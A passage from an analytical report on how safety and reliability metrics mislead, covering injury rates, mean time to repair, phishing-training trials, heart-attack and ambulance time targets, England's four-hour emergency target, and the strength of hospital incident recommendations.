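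Yorio and colleagues cite Bellamy's analysis of 23,000 serious incidents, in which minor events were informative about severe ones only within the same hazard category. The near misses that mines must report are roof falls and explosions, which also kill miners. TRIR mixes different hazards, and US investigators concluded after the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery that such rates do not effectively predict catastrophes. A count of near misses for one deadly hazard is therefore a more promising metric than an overall injury rate.

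### When people stop reporting injuries

In some industries, lower injury counts go with more deaths. Yorio and colleagues cite research in which most US states with high death rates had low rates of non-fatal injury, and vice versa. In commercial aviation, more reported incidents were associated with fewer deaths. In construction, efforts to reduce an already low injury count to zero were associated with a greater likelihood of deaths. One likely reason is that injuries are easier to hide than deaths, so a workplace where people report every injury looks more dangerous in the records than one where they don't.

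In the mining data, mines that had a fatal event reported 67% more near misses the next year, but had no significant change in any category of injury. Yorio and colleagues think miners became more willing to report. A rising count of near misses may therefore reflect either greater danger or a greater willingness to report.

Incentive pay can make the problem worse. Cooper's *Take with a large pinch of salt*, a review of injury metrics for safety professionals, describes schemes that pay out when the injury rate falls, which puts pressure on people not to report injuries. They can lower the rate without hiding an injury outright, because the line between first aid and medical treatment is blurred. If the firm with five injuries records one of them as first aid, its TRIR drops from 1.0 to 0.8.

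Cooper cites estimates that employers leave about half of recordable incidents out of their reports to regulators, and that British workers fail to report 57–80% of incidents. The British estimate comes from comparing a national survey of workers with the official reports. Some of the error is probably confusion, since a 2015 study by Britain's safety regulator found mistakes in both directions. It found that 25% of the injuries reported as less serious were really major, and 10% of those reported as major were less serious.

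None of these figures compares firms that pay bonuses for low injury rates with firms that do not, so they cannot show how much of the under-reporting is due to bonuses. They do show how easily changes in reporting can distort TRIR. If a company's staff go from reporting 50% of injuries to reporting 40%, its TRIR falls by a fifth with no improvement in safety. Accumulating more hours reduces the random error in a company's TRIR but not the error from under-reporting.

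### Why average repair times mislead

MTTR has a similar problem with small samples, and a worse one with extreme values. According to a Dark Reading article on security metrics, it began in manufacturing, where parts wore out in fairly predictable ways. By contrast, most software incidents are short and a few are extremely long, so the average depends heavily on how many long ones happen to fall in a given quarter.

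In 2021 Štěpán Davidovič, in *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a report published by Google, tested whether MTTR could reveal an improvement that was certainly there. He took the lengths of real incidents at three companies, divided them at random into two groups, and shortened the incidents in one group as if the company had bought a tool that always worked. He then compared the two averages and repeated the process many times. FireHydrant's *What Are MTTx Metrics Good For?* quotes the results, and slides from Nash (2022), in *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics*, give the number of incidents at each company:

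| Company | Incidents in 2019 | Simulations in which MTTR got worse | Simulations in which MTTR improved by at least 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 173 | 38% | 49% |
| B | 103 | 40% | 50% |
| C | 609 | 20% | 64% |

In a later talk, *Rethinking Reliability*, Nash (2022) reported repeating the experiment with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies. The average got worse about a third of the time.

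In *Meet Alice. Alice is impatient*, Brooker (2026), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, imagines a service whose outages have a median length of 30 minutes, with one in a hundred lasting ten hours or more. He assumes a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the lengths follow a bell curve. The mean is then about 69 minutes and the standard deviation about 142. The average of 100 outages has a standard error of 14 minutes, but a 10% improvement lowers the mean by only 7. If the company compares 100 outages before such an improvement with 100 after it, mean time to repair (MTTR) will look worse about 36% of the time. The company would need roughly 6,000 outages in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Averaging the logarithms, which gives less weight to the longest outages, reduces this to about 2,300. Ordinary samples reveal only drastic improvements, since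 detecting even a halving of every outage's length would take about 170 outages in each period.

The average can also show trends when nothing has changed. Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024) simulated months with 25 incidents each, drawing every repair time from the same heavy-tailed distribution with a true mean of 15 minutes. MTTR was below 5 minutes in the first two months, rose to about 12 in the third and then improved steadily until the eighth. These changes were random, but a manager could easily have found an explanation for each one.

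More data would not solve every problem, because an incident's length is a poor guide to its harm. Nash found no correlation between the length and severity of about 7,000 incidents, apart from a tiny effect at two companies. One incident lasted 116 hours because a company was updating some logs and was not very worried about it. People are also inconsistent in deciding when an incident started and ended.

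MTTR also gives each outage equal weight, however many customers it affects. Someone who arrives at a random moment is 20 times as likely to encounter a given ten-hour outage as a given 30-minute one. In Brooker's example, MTTR is just over one hour, but the outage a customer encounters lasts about six hours on average. Brooker describes the six hours as the customers' mean time to recovery, but by his formula they wait about three hours, because on average they arrive halfway through the outage.

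For structural fixes, the most serious flaw of MTTR is that it leaves out how often things break, as the pumps at Lima illustrated. Prevention can even raise MTTR. For example, a service might have 90 outages of 10 minutes and 10 outages of 300 minutes in a year. Its MTTR is 39 minutes and its total downtime is 65 hours. Engineers then redesign the part that caused all the short outages. Downtime falls to 50 hours, but MTTR rises to 300 minutes. A team judged on MTTR would have been better off leaving the fault in place and continuing to repair it quickly. This bias against prevention would remain even if every outage were measured perfectly.

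The newest data on software outages are another reason for caution. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), a study of incidents at Microsoft, found that time to mitigation differed greatly between services that run large language models and other cloud services. A company's MTTR will therefore change as it adds AI services, even if its engineers work as before. Serious incidents are also few. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) covers 156 high-severity incidents in systems that run trained models for users. If their durations were as skewed as in Brooker's example, the 95% margin of error on the average would be about a third in either direction.

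Companies still use MTTR. GitLab's *Incident Metrics*, part of the software company's public handbook, includes an MTTR dashboard. It also sets a target for automatic alarms to catch more than 80% of serious incidents before a customer reports them. A percentage like this is steadier than an average outage length, because one very long outage counts no more than any other.

### From a noisy metric to a budget

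The evidence against injury rates and repair times as metrics is strong when events are few and changes are small, as in most yearly comparisons. But it does not show that either metric influenced spending. Hallowell and colleagues note that companies use total recordable incident rate (TRIR) to select contractors and evaluate managers, and Cooper cites a finding that about one in five safety professionals are held accountable for injury rates and similar figures. Judging contractors and staff this way may or may not affect how much a company spends on training or redesign.

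Noise in injury rates could work against the drift of spending toward measurable response. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the more random error a metric has, the smaller the best bonus tied to it, so an employer who understood how unreliable TRIR was would tie little money to it. An employer who took a fall from 1.2 to 1.0 for real progress might tie more. Injury records alone cannot show which kind of employer a company is, because it can publish its TRIR every year and still base its safety budget on scaffolding inspections.

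## Trials and natural experiments with training and time targets

Injury and repair-time records rarely show whether a safety programme works, because a rate can fall by luck or because people report less. Randomised trials avoid much of this problem because researchers assign the programme at random and compare the people who get it with those who don't. Cybersecurity has several large trials of staff training, which is one of the easiest kinds of safety work to count. Most of the evidence on time targets in hospitals and ambulance services comes from registries and from natural experiments, in which some feature of a policy substitutes for random assignment.

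### Teaching staff to spot phishing

Phishing emails trick people into opening a harmful link or typing a password into a fake website. Employers usually respond with an annual online course and with embedded training, in which the IT department sends staff a fake phishing email and anyone who clicks the link lands on a page that explains the mistake. Both produce figures that an insurer or regulator can check, such as the share of staff who finished the course or clicked the link. The US health department recommends both for medium and large healthcare organisations.

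Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) tested phishing training at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. The hospital system randomly divided its 19,789 employees into five groups of about 3,950, and each employee received one fake phishing email in each of eight months in 2023. In four groups, employees who clicked saw a training page. The page was either generic or tailored to the email, and either plain text or an interactive quiz. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only a "404 error" page.

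Averaged over the ten emails in the study, 13.8% of the control group clicked, compared with 12.0% of the trained groups (a difference of 1.7 percentage points before rounding). After adjustment for the email and other factors, training lowered the odds of a click by 9.5%, with a 95% interval of 5% to 14%. The effect is therefore probably real, but the choice of email mattered far more:

| Subject of the fake email | Control group clicked | Trained groups clicked (average) |
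|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

An employer that sent the vacation email in January and the password email in December could report that clicks had fallen by about 95%, even if it had taught its employees nothing. An AI developer could similarly raise a model's safety score by training it on the test.

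The small average difference matters even less to an attacker who needs only one person to click. If staff click independently at these average rates, the chance that at least one of ten recipients clicks is 77% without training and 72% with it. With 50 recipients, the chance is above 99% in either case.

Few employees paid the training much attention. They completed only 24% of sessions, and more than half of all sessions ended within ten seconds. Depending on the version, 37–51% of sessions had a recorded length of zero, although some browsers may have blocked the timer. Embedded training also reaches only those who click, about 10% of staff for a typical email, so only about one employee in 40 would have finished a lesson in a typical month. The others were still at risk, since 56% of all staff clicked at least once in eight months.

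The evidence does not show that the hospital should have pushed for higher completion. People who had finished at least one interactive quiz had 19% lower odds of clicking later than others who were offered quizzes. But with the plain-text pages, each additional session completed went with 18.5% higher odds, and more total time on the training pages had no overall benefit. Nobody assigned people to finish, so these comparisons may reflect who chose to. Ho and colleagues argue that the quiz probably taught something, because if finishing were merely a sign of a careful employee, people who finished the plain-text page should also have done better. The difference between the two tasks weakens this argument. Finishing a quiz means answering every question, while finishing a text page takes one click at the bottom, so the two may attract different people.

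The annual course had a much better completion rate, with an average of 83.7% of staff up to date when a fake email arrived. Yet people who had taken the course in the past month clicked about as often as people who were overdue for it, so a board that watched the completion rate would have learned almost nothing about who was likely to click. The course might still have some lasting benefit that everyone shared, which this comparison could not detect because every employee had been assigned it.

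*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), a 15-month trial of more than 14,000 employees at another company, found that those who received embedded training went on to fail more phishing tests than the control group. According to Ho and colleagues, the employees received eight fake emails, and the training was a page of text with a button for an optional exercise. An earlier randomised trial by Caputo and colleagues, with three rounds of emails, found no significant difference. The group that ran the 15-month trial later did a smaller study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), which found a small improvement. However, training did no better than an email that warned of consequences for the next failure, which suggests that people benefited from the reminder rather than the lesson. Making the training compulsory or rewarding people for it did not help.

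Some evidence is more favourable. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports that unsafe responses at one organisation fell from 8.5% in January to 2.8% in August, and averaged 4.2% in the last quarter. It attributes a 52% reduction to the training. But these figures are a trend over time, and the rate also changed with hiring and holidays. At UC San Diego Health, using a different email could change the rate by much more. A survey of 7,089 Korean organisations, cited by Ho and colleagues, found fewer security incidents where staff spent more time on training, but organisations that train a lot may also be careful in other ways. The randomised trials deserve more weight, and they make a large benefit from embedded training in its usual form unlikely.

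Staff were more useful for detecting attacks. Lain and colleagues found that employees' reports of suspicious emails let the company detect new phishing campaigns quickly, with a manageable workload, and that employees kept reporting over long periods. The time to the first report could therefore be a useful response metric. Ho and colleagues did not measure reporting, so training may improve it in ways that click rates don't show.

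### A login that works even when people are fooled

The structural alternative is to make passwords harder to steal or useless once stolen. With a hardware security key, a small device that the employee plugs in or taps, the login depends on a cryptographic reply that is valid only for the real website's address. A fake site gets a reply it cannot use, so the key, like the spinal connector, does not rely on anyone noticing the danger. A password manager offers weaker protection because it fills in a password only at the correct address, but a determined employee can still copy the password into a fake site by hand.

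Ho and colleagues think that an organisation with limited money would probably do better to spend it on tools such as security keys than on training. This is their judgement, as their trial did not include a group with security keys. The case for keys is convincing for stolen passwords, but a key does nothing when someone installs malicious software or pays a false invoice because of an email. Keys also cost money and create practical problems, such as what to do when a nurse loses one during a shift. The trials support the claim that completion rates are a poor guide to risk, but they don't show how much more a given budget would achieve if spent on keys.

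It is also unclear whether employers chose training simply because they could count it, since a hospital can just as easily count the accounts that require a security key. Ho and colleagues attribute the use of training partly to industry and regulatory pressure for actions that an auditor can verify, and partly to many earlier studies in which training worked. Much of that research took place in laboratories, and in one study volunteers spent 15 minutes on the material. An employer who bought training ten years ago because of this research was following the evidence, so the description of drift fits only those who keep buying it for the certificate.

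### Faster treatment for heart attacks

In the most urgent kind of heart attack, a blocked artery cuts off blood to the heart muscle until doctors reopen it, usually by inflating a tiny balloon inside. Hospitals track the time from the patient's arrival to the reopening of the artery, called door-to-balloon time, and guidelines set a goal of 90 minutes. Unlike a training certificate, this metric measures a delay that does physical damage.

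*Door-to-Balloon Time and Mortality among Patients Undergoing Primary PCI* (Menees, Peterson and colleagues, 2013) examined nearly 97,000 American admissions between 2005 and 2009. Typical door-to-balloon time fell from 83 to 67 minutes, and the share of patients treated within 90 minutes rose from 60% to 83%. In-hospital mortality hardly changed. *The Irreversible March of Time*, a 2025 review, reports a rate of 4.7–5.0% throughout, after adjustment for differences between patients. Deaths within 30 days did not change significantly either, and Menees and colleagues concluded that saving more lives would take additional strategies.

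NEJM, which published the paper, reported on its blog that some experts feared people would conclude that hospitals should stop trying to be faster, when the real explanation was that more and different patients were getting the procedure. Nallamothu, Normand and colleagues (2015) tested that explanation in *Relation Between Door-to-Balloon Times and Mortality After Primary Percutaneous Coronary Intervention* by analysing individual patients and yearly trends together. Their sample was 150,116 procedures between 2005 and 2011, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Shorter time to angioplasty may improve heart attack outcomes*. Individual patients were still more likely to survive if doctors treated them sooner, but the mix of patients had changed, which pushed up the overall death rate.

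Faster treatment can lower the death rate among both low-risk and high-risk patients while a hospital's overall death rate rises, if more of its patients are high-risk. In an invented example, 90% of patients are low-risk and 3% of them die, while 20% of the high-risk patients die, so the overall death rate is 4.7%. Faster treatment then cuts the death rate by a tenth in each group, to 2.7% and 18%. If the high-risk share of patients also grows from 10% to 15%, the overall death rate rises to 5.0%.

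*Annual Trends in Total Ischemic Time and One-Year Fatalities* covers 70,093 patients treated in Poland between 2006 and 2013. The time from first symptoms to treatment fell from 268 to 230 minutes, but deaths within a year rose from 7.1% to 10.8% as patients became sicker. Patients who waited longer still had a higher risk of death, even after adjustment for the year.

But in the individual comparisons, unlike the yearly ones, some of the link between delay and death may be due to how sick the patients were. A patient who arrives unconscious, for example, may need other treatment before the balloon and is also more likely to die. *Re-examining the effect of door-to-balloon delay on STEMI outcomes* studied this problem in 4,343 patients at six Australian hospitals. After adjustment for recorded differences, patients who waited more than 90 minutes had 2.8 more deaths in hospital per 100 than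 those who did not (95% interval 1.0 to 4.6). When the researchers also tried to allow for unrecorded differences, the estimate rose to 20.7 per 100, with an interval from −2.6 to 44.0. Their best guess is still that delay increases deaths, but the interval is wide enough to include no effect.

The smaller Australian figure suggests roughly what benefit American hospitals might have expected. If a delay beyond 90 minutes causes 2.8 extra deaths per 100 patients, moving 23% of patients under the limit should lower the death rate by about 0.6 percentage points. Nearly 97,000 admissions are enough to detect a fall of that size if nothing else changes. Either the benefit of speed was smaller than this or changes in the patients hid it, and probably both were partly true.

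The metric also leaves out the time before the patient reaches the hospital. If total delay in the United States was similar to that in Poland, the 16 minutes saved at the hospital were only about 6% of it. The effort may have been well worth it, but these data cannot show whether hospitals would have saved more lives by helping people recognise symptoms and call an ambulance sooner.

### The eight-minute ambulance target

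The clearest evidence that people follow a metric comes from ambulances. England and Wales both set a target for 2001 of reaching 75% of the most urgent calls (category A) within eight minutes. The stated reason was that this could save up to 1,800 heart attack patients under 75 each year. From 2002 to 2005, however, only England built the target into public "star ratings". A service that reached fewer than 65% of these calls in time would get no stars, the press would name it as failing, and its chief executive might lose the job. When the Welsh service fell short, the Welsh government lowered the target to 65% and then to 60%.

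*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) compared services in England, Wales and Scotland. In 2000–01, just before the ratings, three of England's 32 ambulance services met the target. By 2004–05, 26 of 31 did, while Wales and Scotland remained below 60% on average. Spending does not seem to explain the gap, since Wales spent more per person than rural English services and performed worse.

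Response times did not improve for calls outside the main target. Less urgent calls had a separate time limit, 14 minutes in towns and 19 in rural areas, but it had little effect on the ratings. The number of English services that reached 95% of these calls in time fell from 18 in 2001–02 to 11 in 2003–04, as the multitask model would predict. Staff also alleged that some services had moved ambulances out of rural areas, where they could rarely arrive within eight minutes.

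Some of the reported improvement in England was false. The number of responses should fall smoothly as response times get longer, so health inspectors looked for a sudden drop just after the eight-minute limit. They fitted a line to the number of responses between 7:01 and 8:00 and used it to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00. A count far below the prediction suggested that somebody had changed the times. About a third of services had "corrected" them in this way. The inspectors estimated that even the most blatant changes added at most 6% to a service's performance, while performance had risen by up to 20% since 1999, so most of the reported gain in speed was probably real.

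The evidence is less clear on whether the right patients got the fast response. Each service decided for itself which calls were life-threatening, and the share it put in category A varied fivefold. This let control rooms reserve category A for calls that an ambulance could reach in time, or change a call's category afterwards. The inspectors found hard evidence of this at only one service, but a 2006 audit found that some services had recategorised calls after the event. The audit found inaccurate records at six of 31 services, including some that had started the clock late. At Wiltshire, which the inspectors had already identified as one of the worst offenders, control-room staff changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006.

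Bevan and Hamblin give no figures on whether more patients survived. The medical case for speed was sound. In Scottish data, 6% of people whose hearts stopped survived to leave hospital, and researchers estimated that faster responses could raise this to 8–10%. But the same researchers recommended giving defibrillators to firefighters, who have many more stations than the ambulance service and had to reach 90% of fires within five minutes. An eight-minute ambulance target does little to encourage equipping firefighters. Bevan and Hamblin suggested also measuring whether services carried defibrillators and how often crews restarted a patient's heart, which could have revealed whether responses were getting faster without more hearts being restarted.

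England replaced the system in 2017 with four categories based on clinical need. According to the Nuffield Trust's *Ambulance response times*, services consistently missed the new targets from early 2021. Wankhade, Murphy and Heath, in *Written evidence (AES0028)*, told a parliamentary inquiry that the country still judged its ambulances mainly by response times, despite research supporting more attention to quality and outcomes.

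Ambulances were late partly because of another target. Some hospitals kept patients waiting outside in ambulances until staff were confident of dealing with them within four hours of entering the emergency department.

### How the four-hour target reduced deaths

From 2004, English hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the target to 95% in 2010. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed the target in any week paid about $300 for each patient who had stayed too long, more than twice the average payment for treating a patient. Computers tracked every patient, and one medical student complained that a name "lights up like a Christmas tree" after three hours. The strong incentives and arbitrary limit gave reason to expect worse care.

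Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, found that deaths fell instead. They could not compare hospitals with and without the target, because it applied to all of them, and there were no systematic records of waiting times from before it began. They relied on the behaviour of hospitals near the limit. A graph of how long patients stayed has a huge spike just before four hours, which a hospital without a target would have no reason to produce. The method, known as bunching, uses that spike in four steps:

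1. Count the patients who left in each ten-minute interval. Fit a smooth curve to those who left within three hours or after 400 minutes, on the assumption that the target did not affect them, and extend it across the gap. The curve estimates when patients would have left without a target.
2. Compare the curve with the real figures. The surplus of patients just before four hours must be people who would otherwise have stayed longer.
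3. Fit a similar curve to death rates. Use it to calculate the death rate to expect among patients who left in the fourth hour, if the target had changed only when they left and not their chance of survival.
4. Subtract this expected rate from the real one. The difference is the effect of the target.

The third step matters because patients hurried by the target differ from those who would have left in the fourth hour anyway. Suppose 70% of the patients who left in that hour would have done so without a target, and 2.5% of patients like them die within 30 days. The other 30% would have stayed longer, and 3.7% of patients like them die within 30 days. The expected death rate is 0.7 × 2.5% + 0.3 × 3.7%, or about 2.9%. If only 2.5% actually die, the target has prevented roughly four deaths per 1,000 patients.

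Those percentages are invented, but the result is close to what Gruber and colleagues found. The target shortened stays by an average of 21 minutes for patients in the affected range, and by 59 minutes for those whom hospitals moved under the limit. Deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%. The reduction shrank to about 3% for deaths within a year, so some patients gained only months. Gruber and colleagues estimate that 17,800 more patients survived for at least 30 days in 2012/13 because of the target. The version published in 2023 reports the same 21-minute and 14% reductions.

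This conclusion would be wrong if hospitals had hurried mainly the patients who were likely to survive. Gruber and colleagues checked for this by applying the same method to things a hospital cannot change, such as age. If hospitals had picked out younger patients, the target would have appeared to affect age. It did not, and it did not appear to affect the risk of death predicted from age, sex, past illness and arrival by ambulance. The hurried patients did have slightly worse medical histories, which would make the target look less effective than it was. Doctors also had little chance to choose, because in a typical hospital only three or four patients were approaching the limit in any hour, with about as many doctors on duty.

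The method also assumes that hospitals did not neglect people who would have left within three hours. Gruber and colleagues tested this by looking at new arrivals when many other patients were close to the limit. New patients likely to need more than three hours did wait longer, as staff turned to those about to miss the target, but patients likely to need less time did not. This is reassuring about patients inside the department. However, the data start at arrival there, so they do not cover harm to someone held outside in an ambulance, or to someone at home whose ambulance was stuck in the queue.

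Hospitals did game the target by admitting more patients, because admission to a ward ends the measured wait. The target raised the chance of admission by 4.6 percentage points, or 12%. The extra admissions brought no significant increase in procedures or length of stay, so many of them seem to have been made only to meet the target. They raised hospital payments by about $126 per patient. If the benefit lasted only one year, the target cost about $43,000 per year of life saved, just above the $28,000 to $42,000 that British health officials use as a benchmark. If the benefit lasted longer, the cost per year of life saved was lower. These figures compare the target with no target at all, so they do not show whether spending the same money on more beds or doctors would have saved more lives.

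### When a time target helps

The four-hour target mostly saved the lives of people for whom delay is dangerous. Death rates fell most among patients with blood poisoning, strokes and other damage to blood vessels. Circulatory, respiratory and digestive conditions accounted for about 70% of the fall in deaths. Cancer deaths, which an hour's delay in an emergency department is unlikely to affect, did not change significantly.

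Gruber and colleagues also compared groups of patients to check that faster care, rather than the extra admissions, explained the fall in deaths. The target saved more time for patients with severe diagnoses but did not increase their admissions any more than other patients', and their death rates fell the most. On days when the wards were full, the target caused fewer extra admissions but saved about as much time and prevented about as many deaths. This evidence is indirect, but it fits later research on long waits. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* describes a study of more than five million patients in England between 2016 and 2018, which found one extra death for every 82 patients admitted six to eight hours after arrival. *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality* (Black, 2022) used this study to argue against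 NHS England's plan to abolish the target.

A time target also needs a clock that staff cannot easily alter. Ambulance control rooms could change the recorded time, the start of the clock or the category of the call, and any of these changes could make a missed target look met. Emergency departments could do some of the same things, and part of their spike at four hours may be false. But Gruber and colleagues took deaths from official records, which a false departure time would not change. An outcome recorded by someone other than the staff under pressure is a good check on the clock, provided that enough people are at risk for a change to show. A company that tests its staff with fake phishing emails has no such check if it relies on click rates, because it also chooses how hard the emails are to spot.

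Finally, the target has to be hard to meet without changing the care. About 48% of the time that English emergency departments saved came from starting treatment sooner, and 45% came from shorter treatment in the department, which got admitted patients to a specialist earlier. Better planning and management raised the share of urgent calls that the London Ambulance Service reached within eight minutes from 40% to 75%. For heart attacks, *The Irreversible March of Time* reports that hospitals have an 89% chance of meeting the 90-minute goal if they call in the team that performs the procedure within 20 minutes of the patient's arrival, and a 28% chance if they take longer. A hospital that changes its procedures so that the call goes out at once has made a lasting improvement to the system, even though it did so to meet a response metric.

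New Zealand set a six-hour target, which was looser than England's. The Health Research Council of New Zealand reports that fewer patients died after its introduction and that admission rates changed little, so hospitals do not seem to have relied on admitting patients just to meet the target. They moved patients out of the emergency department more efficiently and invested heavily in new emergency facilities and short-stay units, where staff can observe a patient before deciding whether to admit. Australia adopted a four-hour limit. A study of 16 hospitals there found less overcrowding, but according to Open Forum it remained unclear whether fewer patients died within 30 days.

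## Records of what organisations fixed after harm

Hospitals in many countries must investigate when they seriously harm a patient and write down what they will change. Staff who have just seen what the hazard can do choose between reminding people to be careful and changing the equipment or system that contributed to the harm, and the reports record their choice. Several research teams have graded these choices from weak to strong on the VA's action hierarchy. Heavy industry has longer records of single disasters, in which investigators trace decisions about one piece of equipment over many years.

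### Mostly training

In *Our first review*, Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020) examined all 214 inquiries into serious incidents at Hong Kong's 43 public hospitals and institutes over two years. The inquiries produced 760 recommendations, of which they rated 626 (82%) weak, 116 (15%) medium and 18 (2%) strong. Training and education accounted for 466 of the recommendations, and only one was for a change to a building.

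Another 104 recommendations were for further study. The reviewers counted these as weak, although they expected some of the studies to lead to stronger actions. Leaving them out lowers the share of weak recommendations only to 80%.

*Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 302 inquiries at one American teaching hospital from 2001 to 2008. The hospital proposed solutions in only 106 of them, because it had decided in the others that care met the standard and needed no action. The paper's abstract gives 731 solutions, but its text and table give 499. The percentages fit the smaller number, since the 100 training solutions are 20% of 499 but only 14% of 731. Training was the most common solution, followed by changes to a process (98) and reminders of an existing policy (76). Changes to the physical environment (24) and to computer systems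 (23) together made up less than a tenth of the total.

In one of these cases, surgeons had left a sponge inside a patient. The inquiry team wrote that the hospital's "counting policy is effective as written despite this occurrence", blamed human error, and proposed reviewing the policy at staff meetings. The hospital investigated 25 cases of objects left in patients over the eight years, and they kept occurring throughout. Kellogg and colleagues suspect that weak solutions were the reason. They may be right, but the cases were rare, at roughly one per 11,000 operations in a hospital that performs about 35,000 a year, and they had no comparison with a hospital that chose stronger solutions.

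More recent audits come from health systems that have urged investigators for years to look beyond individual mistakes. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) graded a random sample of 300 Australian investigations from 2022 and 2023. *Putting the 'Action' in RCA2* (*Joint Commission Journal on Quality and Patient Safety*, 2024) followed 148 actions after 67 events at an American teaching hospital. *From safety science to operational reality* (Peerally, Sutton and colleagues, 2026) graded recommendations by England's national patient safety investigator. *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation* (Lea, Lawton and colleagues, 2023) pooled ten earlier studies, including the Hong Kong audit and the one from the first American hospital.

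| Audit | Items graded | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwok and colleagues, Hong Kong | 760 | 82% | 15% | 2% |
| Bowditch and colleagues, Australia | 1,314 | 43% | 51% | 6% |
| *Putting the ‘Action’ in RCA2*, United States | 148 | 57% | 24% | 10% |
| Peerally and colleagues, England | 39 | 92% | 8% | 0% |
| Lea and colleagues, ten earlier studies | 3,262 | 65% | 28% | 7% |

The American audit lacked enough information to grade the remaining 9%. The Australian total exceeds the 1,006 recommendations in the reports because some recommendations received more than one grade.

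Strong actions are rare in every row, but the split between weak and medium depends heavily on how researchers classify policy changes. In both Hong Kong and Australia, they rated a new policy as weak and the revision of an existing policy as medium. Yet a revised policy seems to depend on people remembering it as much as a new one does. If the 250 Australian recommendations to review or improve a policy counted as weak, the weak share there would rise from 43% to 62%. Australian hospitals may therefore be more similar to Hong Kong's than they appear in the table.

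These percentages are also weak evidence of how money was spent. If each of Hong Kong's 18 strong recommendations cost $200,000 and each of the 626 weak ones cost $2,000, the strong ones would account for about 74% of the combined cost. The real costs are unknown, but a new device or a rebuilt room usually costs far more than a talk at a staff meeting, so most of the money could have gone to structural fixes even though 82% of the recommendations were weak.

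A better measure is the share of incidents that led to at least one strong action, because a hospital that removes a hazard does no harm by also telling its staff about it. In the Australian investigations, all into the most serious category of harm, this share was 20%. Another 10% of investigations proposed only weak actions, and 14% proposed none.

### Why weak actions win

The authority of the people who investigate may matter as much as cost, the more obvious explanation. In several Hong Kong incidents, patients received drugs they were known to be allergic to. Staff had typed the allergy into a free-text box, so the prescribing software could not check it against the drug. Some inquiry panels recommended converting these entries into a form the software could read. Others, faced with the same cause, recommended training or reminded staff to check allergy histories.

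A panel can arrange training within its own department, but changing the electronic records system shared by all of Hong Kong's public hospitals requires several committees, consultations and technical tests. Kwok and colleagues report that this usually takes months, if not years. The panel's colleagues may also blame it for disrupting everyone's work over what they regard as one person's mistake. Recommending training avoids these problems.

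If limited authority were the whole problem, a national investigator might do better than a hospital panel. England set one up in 2016, separate from the hospitals and regulators it investigates, and its staff draw on methods from aviation, rail and shipping. Yet 36 of its 39 graded recommendations were weak and none were strong. (Peerally and colleagues describe a sample of 22 reports, but their table of grades lists only 11.)

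The investigators had expertise and a national audience but no power to compel anyone. In focus groups, they described softening recommendations after the organisations concerned called them unachievable, and said that the right measure was sometimes impossible for lack of money or political will. One senior official who received recommendations said that investigators had neither measured the scale of the problem nor made a business case for fixing it. Another described "drowning" in recommendations from many national bodies.

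The officials have a point, because a hospital system that pays for an expensive redesign has less to spend on other patients, and it needs an estimate of how much harm the redesign would prevent to judge whether it is worthwhile. It is also somewhat unfair to grade these recommendations on a scale made for hospitals, because they went to regulators, professional colleges and other national bodies. These bodies work mainly through standards and guidance, and a national standard can lead hospitals to change their equipment, as happened with the spinal connectors.

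Short deadlines only partly explain why organisations choose administrative measures over more ambitious ones. Hong Kong's panels must report within eight weeks. At the American teaching hospital studied by Kellogg and colleagues, teams had 30 to 60 days and typically met once or twice. But the four British clinical teams studied by Liberati and colleagues had protected time and no inquiry deadline, and were looking for hazards before anyone was harmed. Of the 42 measures they planned, 35 were still administrative.

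Many reformers blame the method of investigation. Investigators who look only at people will naturally recommend changes to people. Hong Kong's hospital authority had last run a central course on root cause analysis in 2009, and its panels often concluded that staff had "violated" a policy when someone had forgotten a step. In 32 of the 300 Australian investigations, investigators attributed the incident only to the people involved, although they claimed to take a systems approach in nearly every report.

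England has since replaced root cause analysis with methods that examine how equipment, tasks and organisation interact. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) compared reports from one mental health trust before and after the change. The later reports scored better for their systems approach and for involving patients and families. But administrative measures made up 89% of their recommendations, up from 82%. The comparison covered only seven reports from each period, and the later cases were all suspected suicides or homicides, while the earlier ones were more varied. Still, it suggests that explaining better what went wrong won't by itself produce stronger remedies.

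A seven-hospital system in Virginia had more success. It brought specialists in human factors (the study of how people interact with equipment and systems) into its inquiries, and the share of events with a strong action rose from 43% to 69%. There was no comparison group, so other changes at those hospitals could also explain the rise. Even so, the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that medicine offers few strong options.

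Hospitals also complete weak actions more often than strong ones. *Putting the 'Action' in RCA2* tracked whether each action was completed, in some cases for more than two years. Staff completed 97.6% of weak actions, 80.6% of intermediate ones and 73.3% of strong ones. There were only 15 strong actions, of which 11 were completed, so the 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from about 45% to 92%. Still, the trend across all three groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

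A manager who wants a high completion rate therefore has a reason to prefer training. Completion is what a head office can see. Hong Kong's authority meets its hospitals every six months to review progress on recommendations, but it does not evaluate whether the recommendations worked. In terms of the multitask model, completion is the measured task and reducing risk is the unmeasured one.

However, most of the imbalance at the American hospital arose before anyone began tracking completion. Weak actions made up 62% of the gradable proposals and 67% of those completed, while strong actions made up 11% and 9%, so failure to finish strong actions weakened the list only slightly. If completion tracking had a large effect, it must have discouraged people from proposing actions they might not finish. None of the audits tested this, and the simpler explanations of cost and authority would also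 account for the same list.

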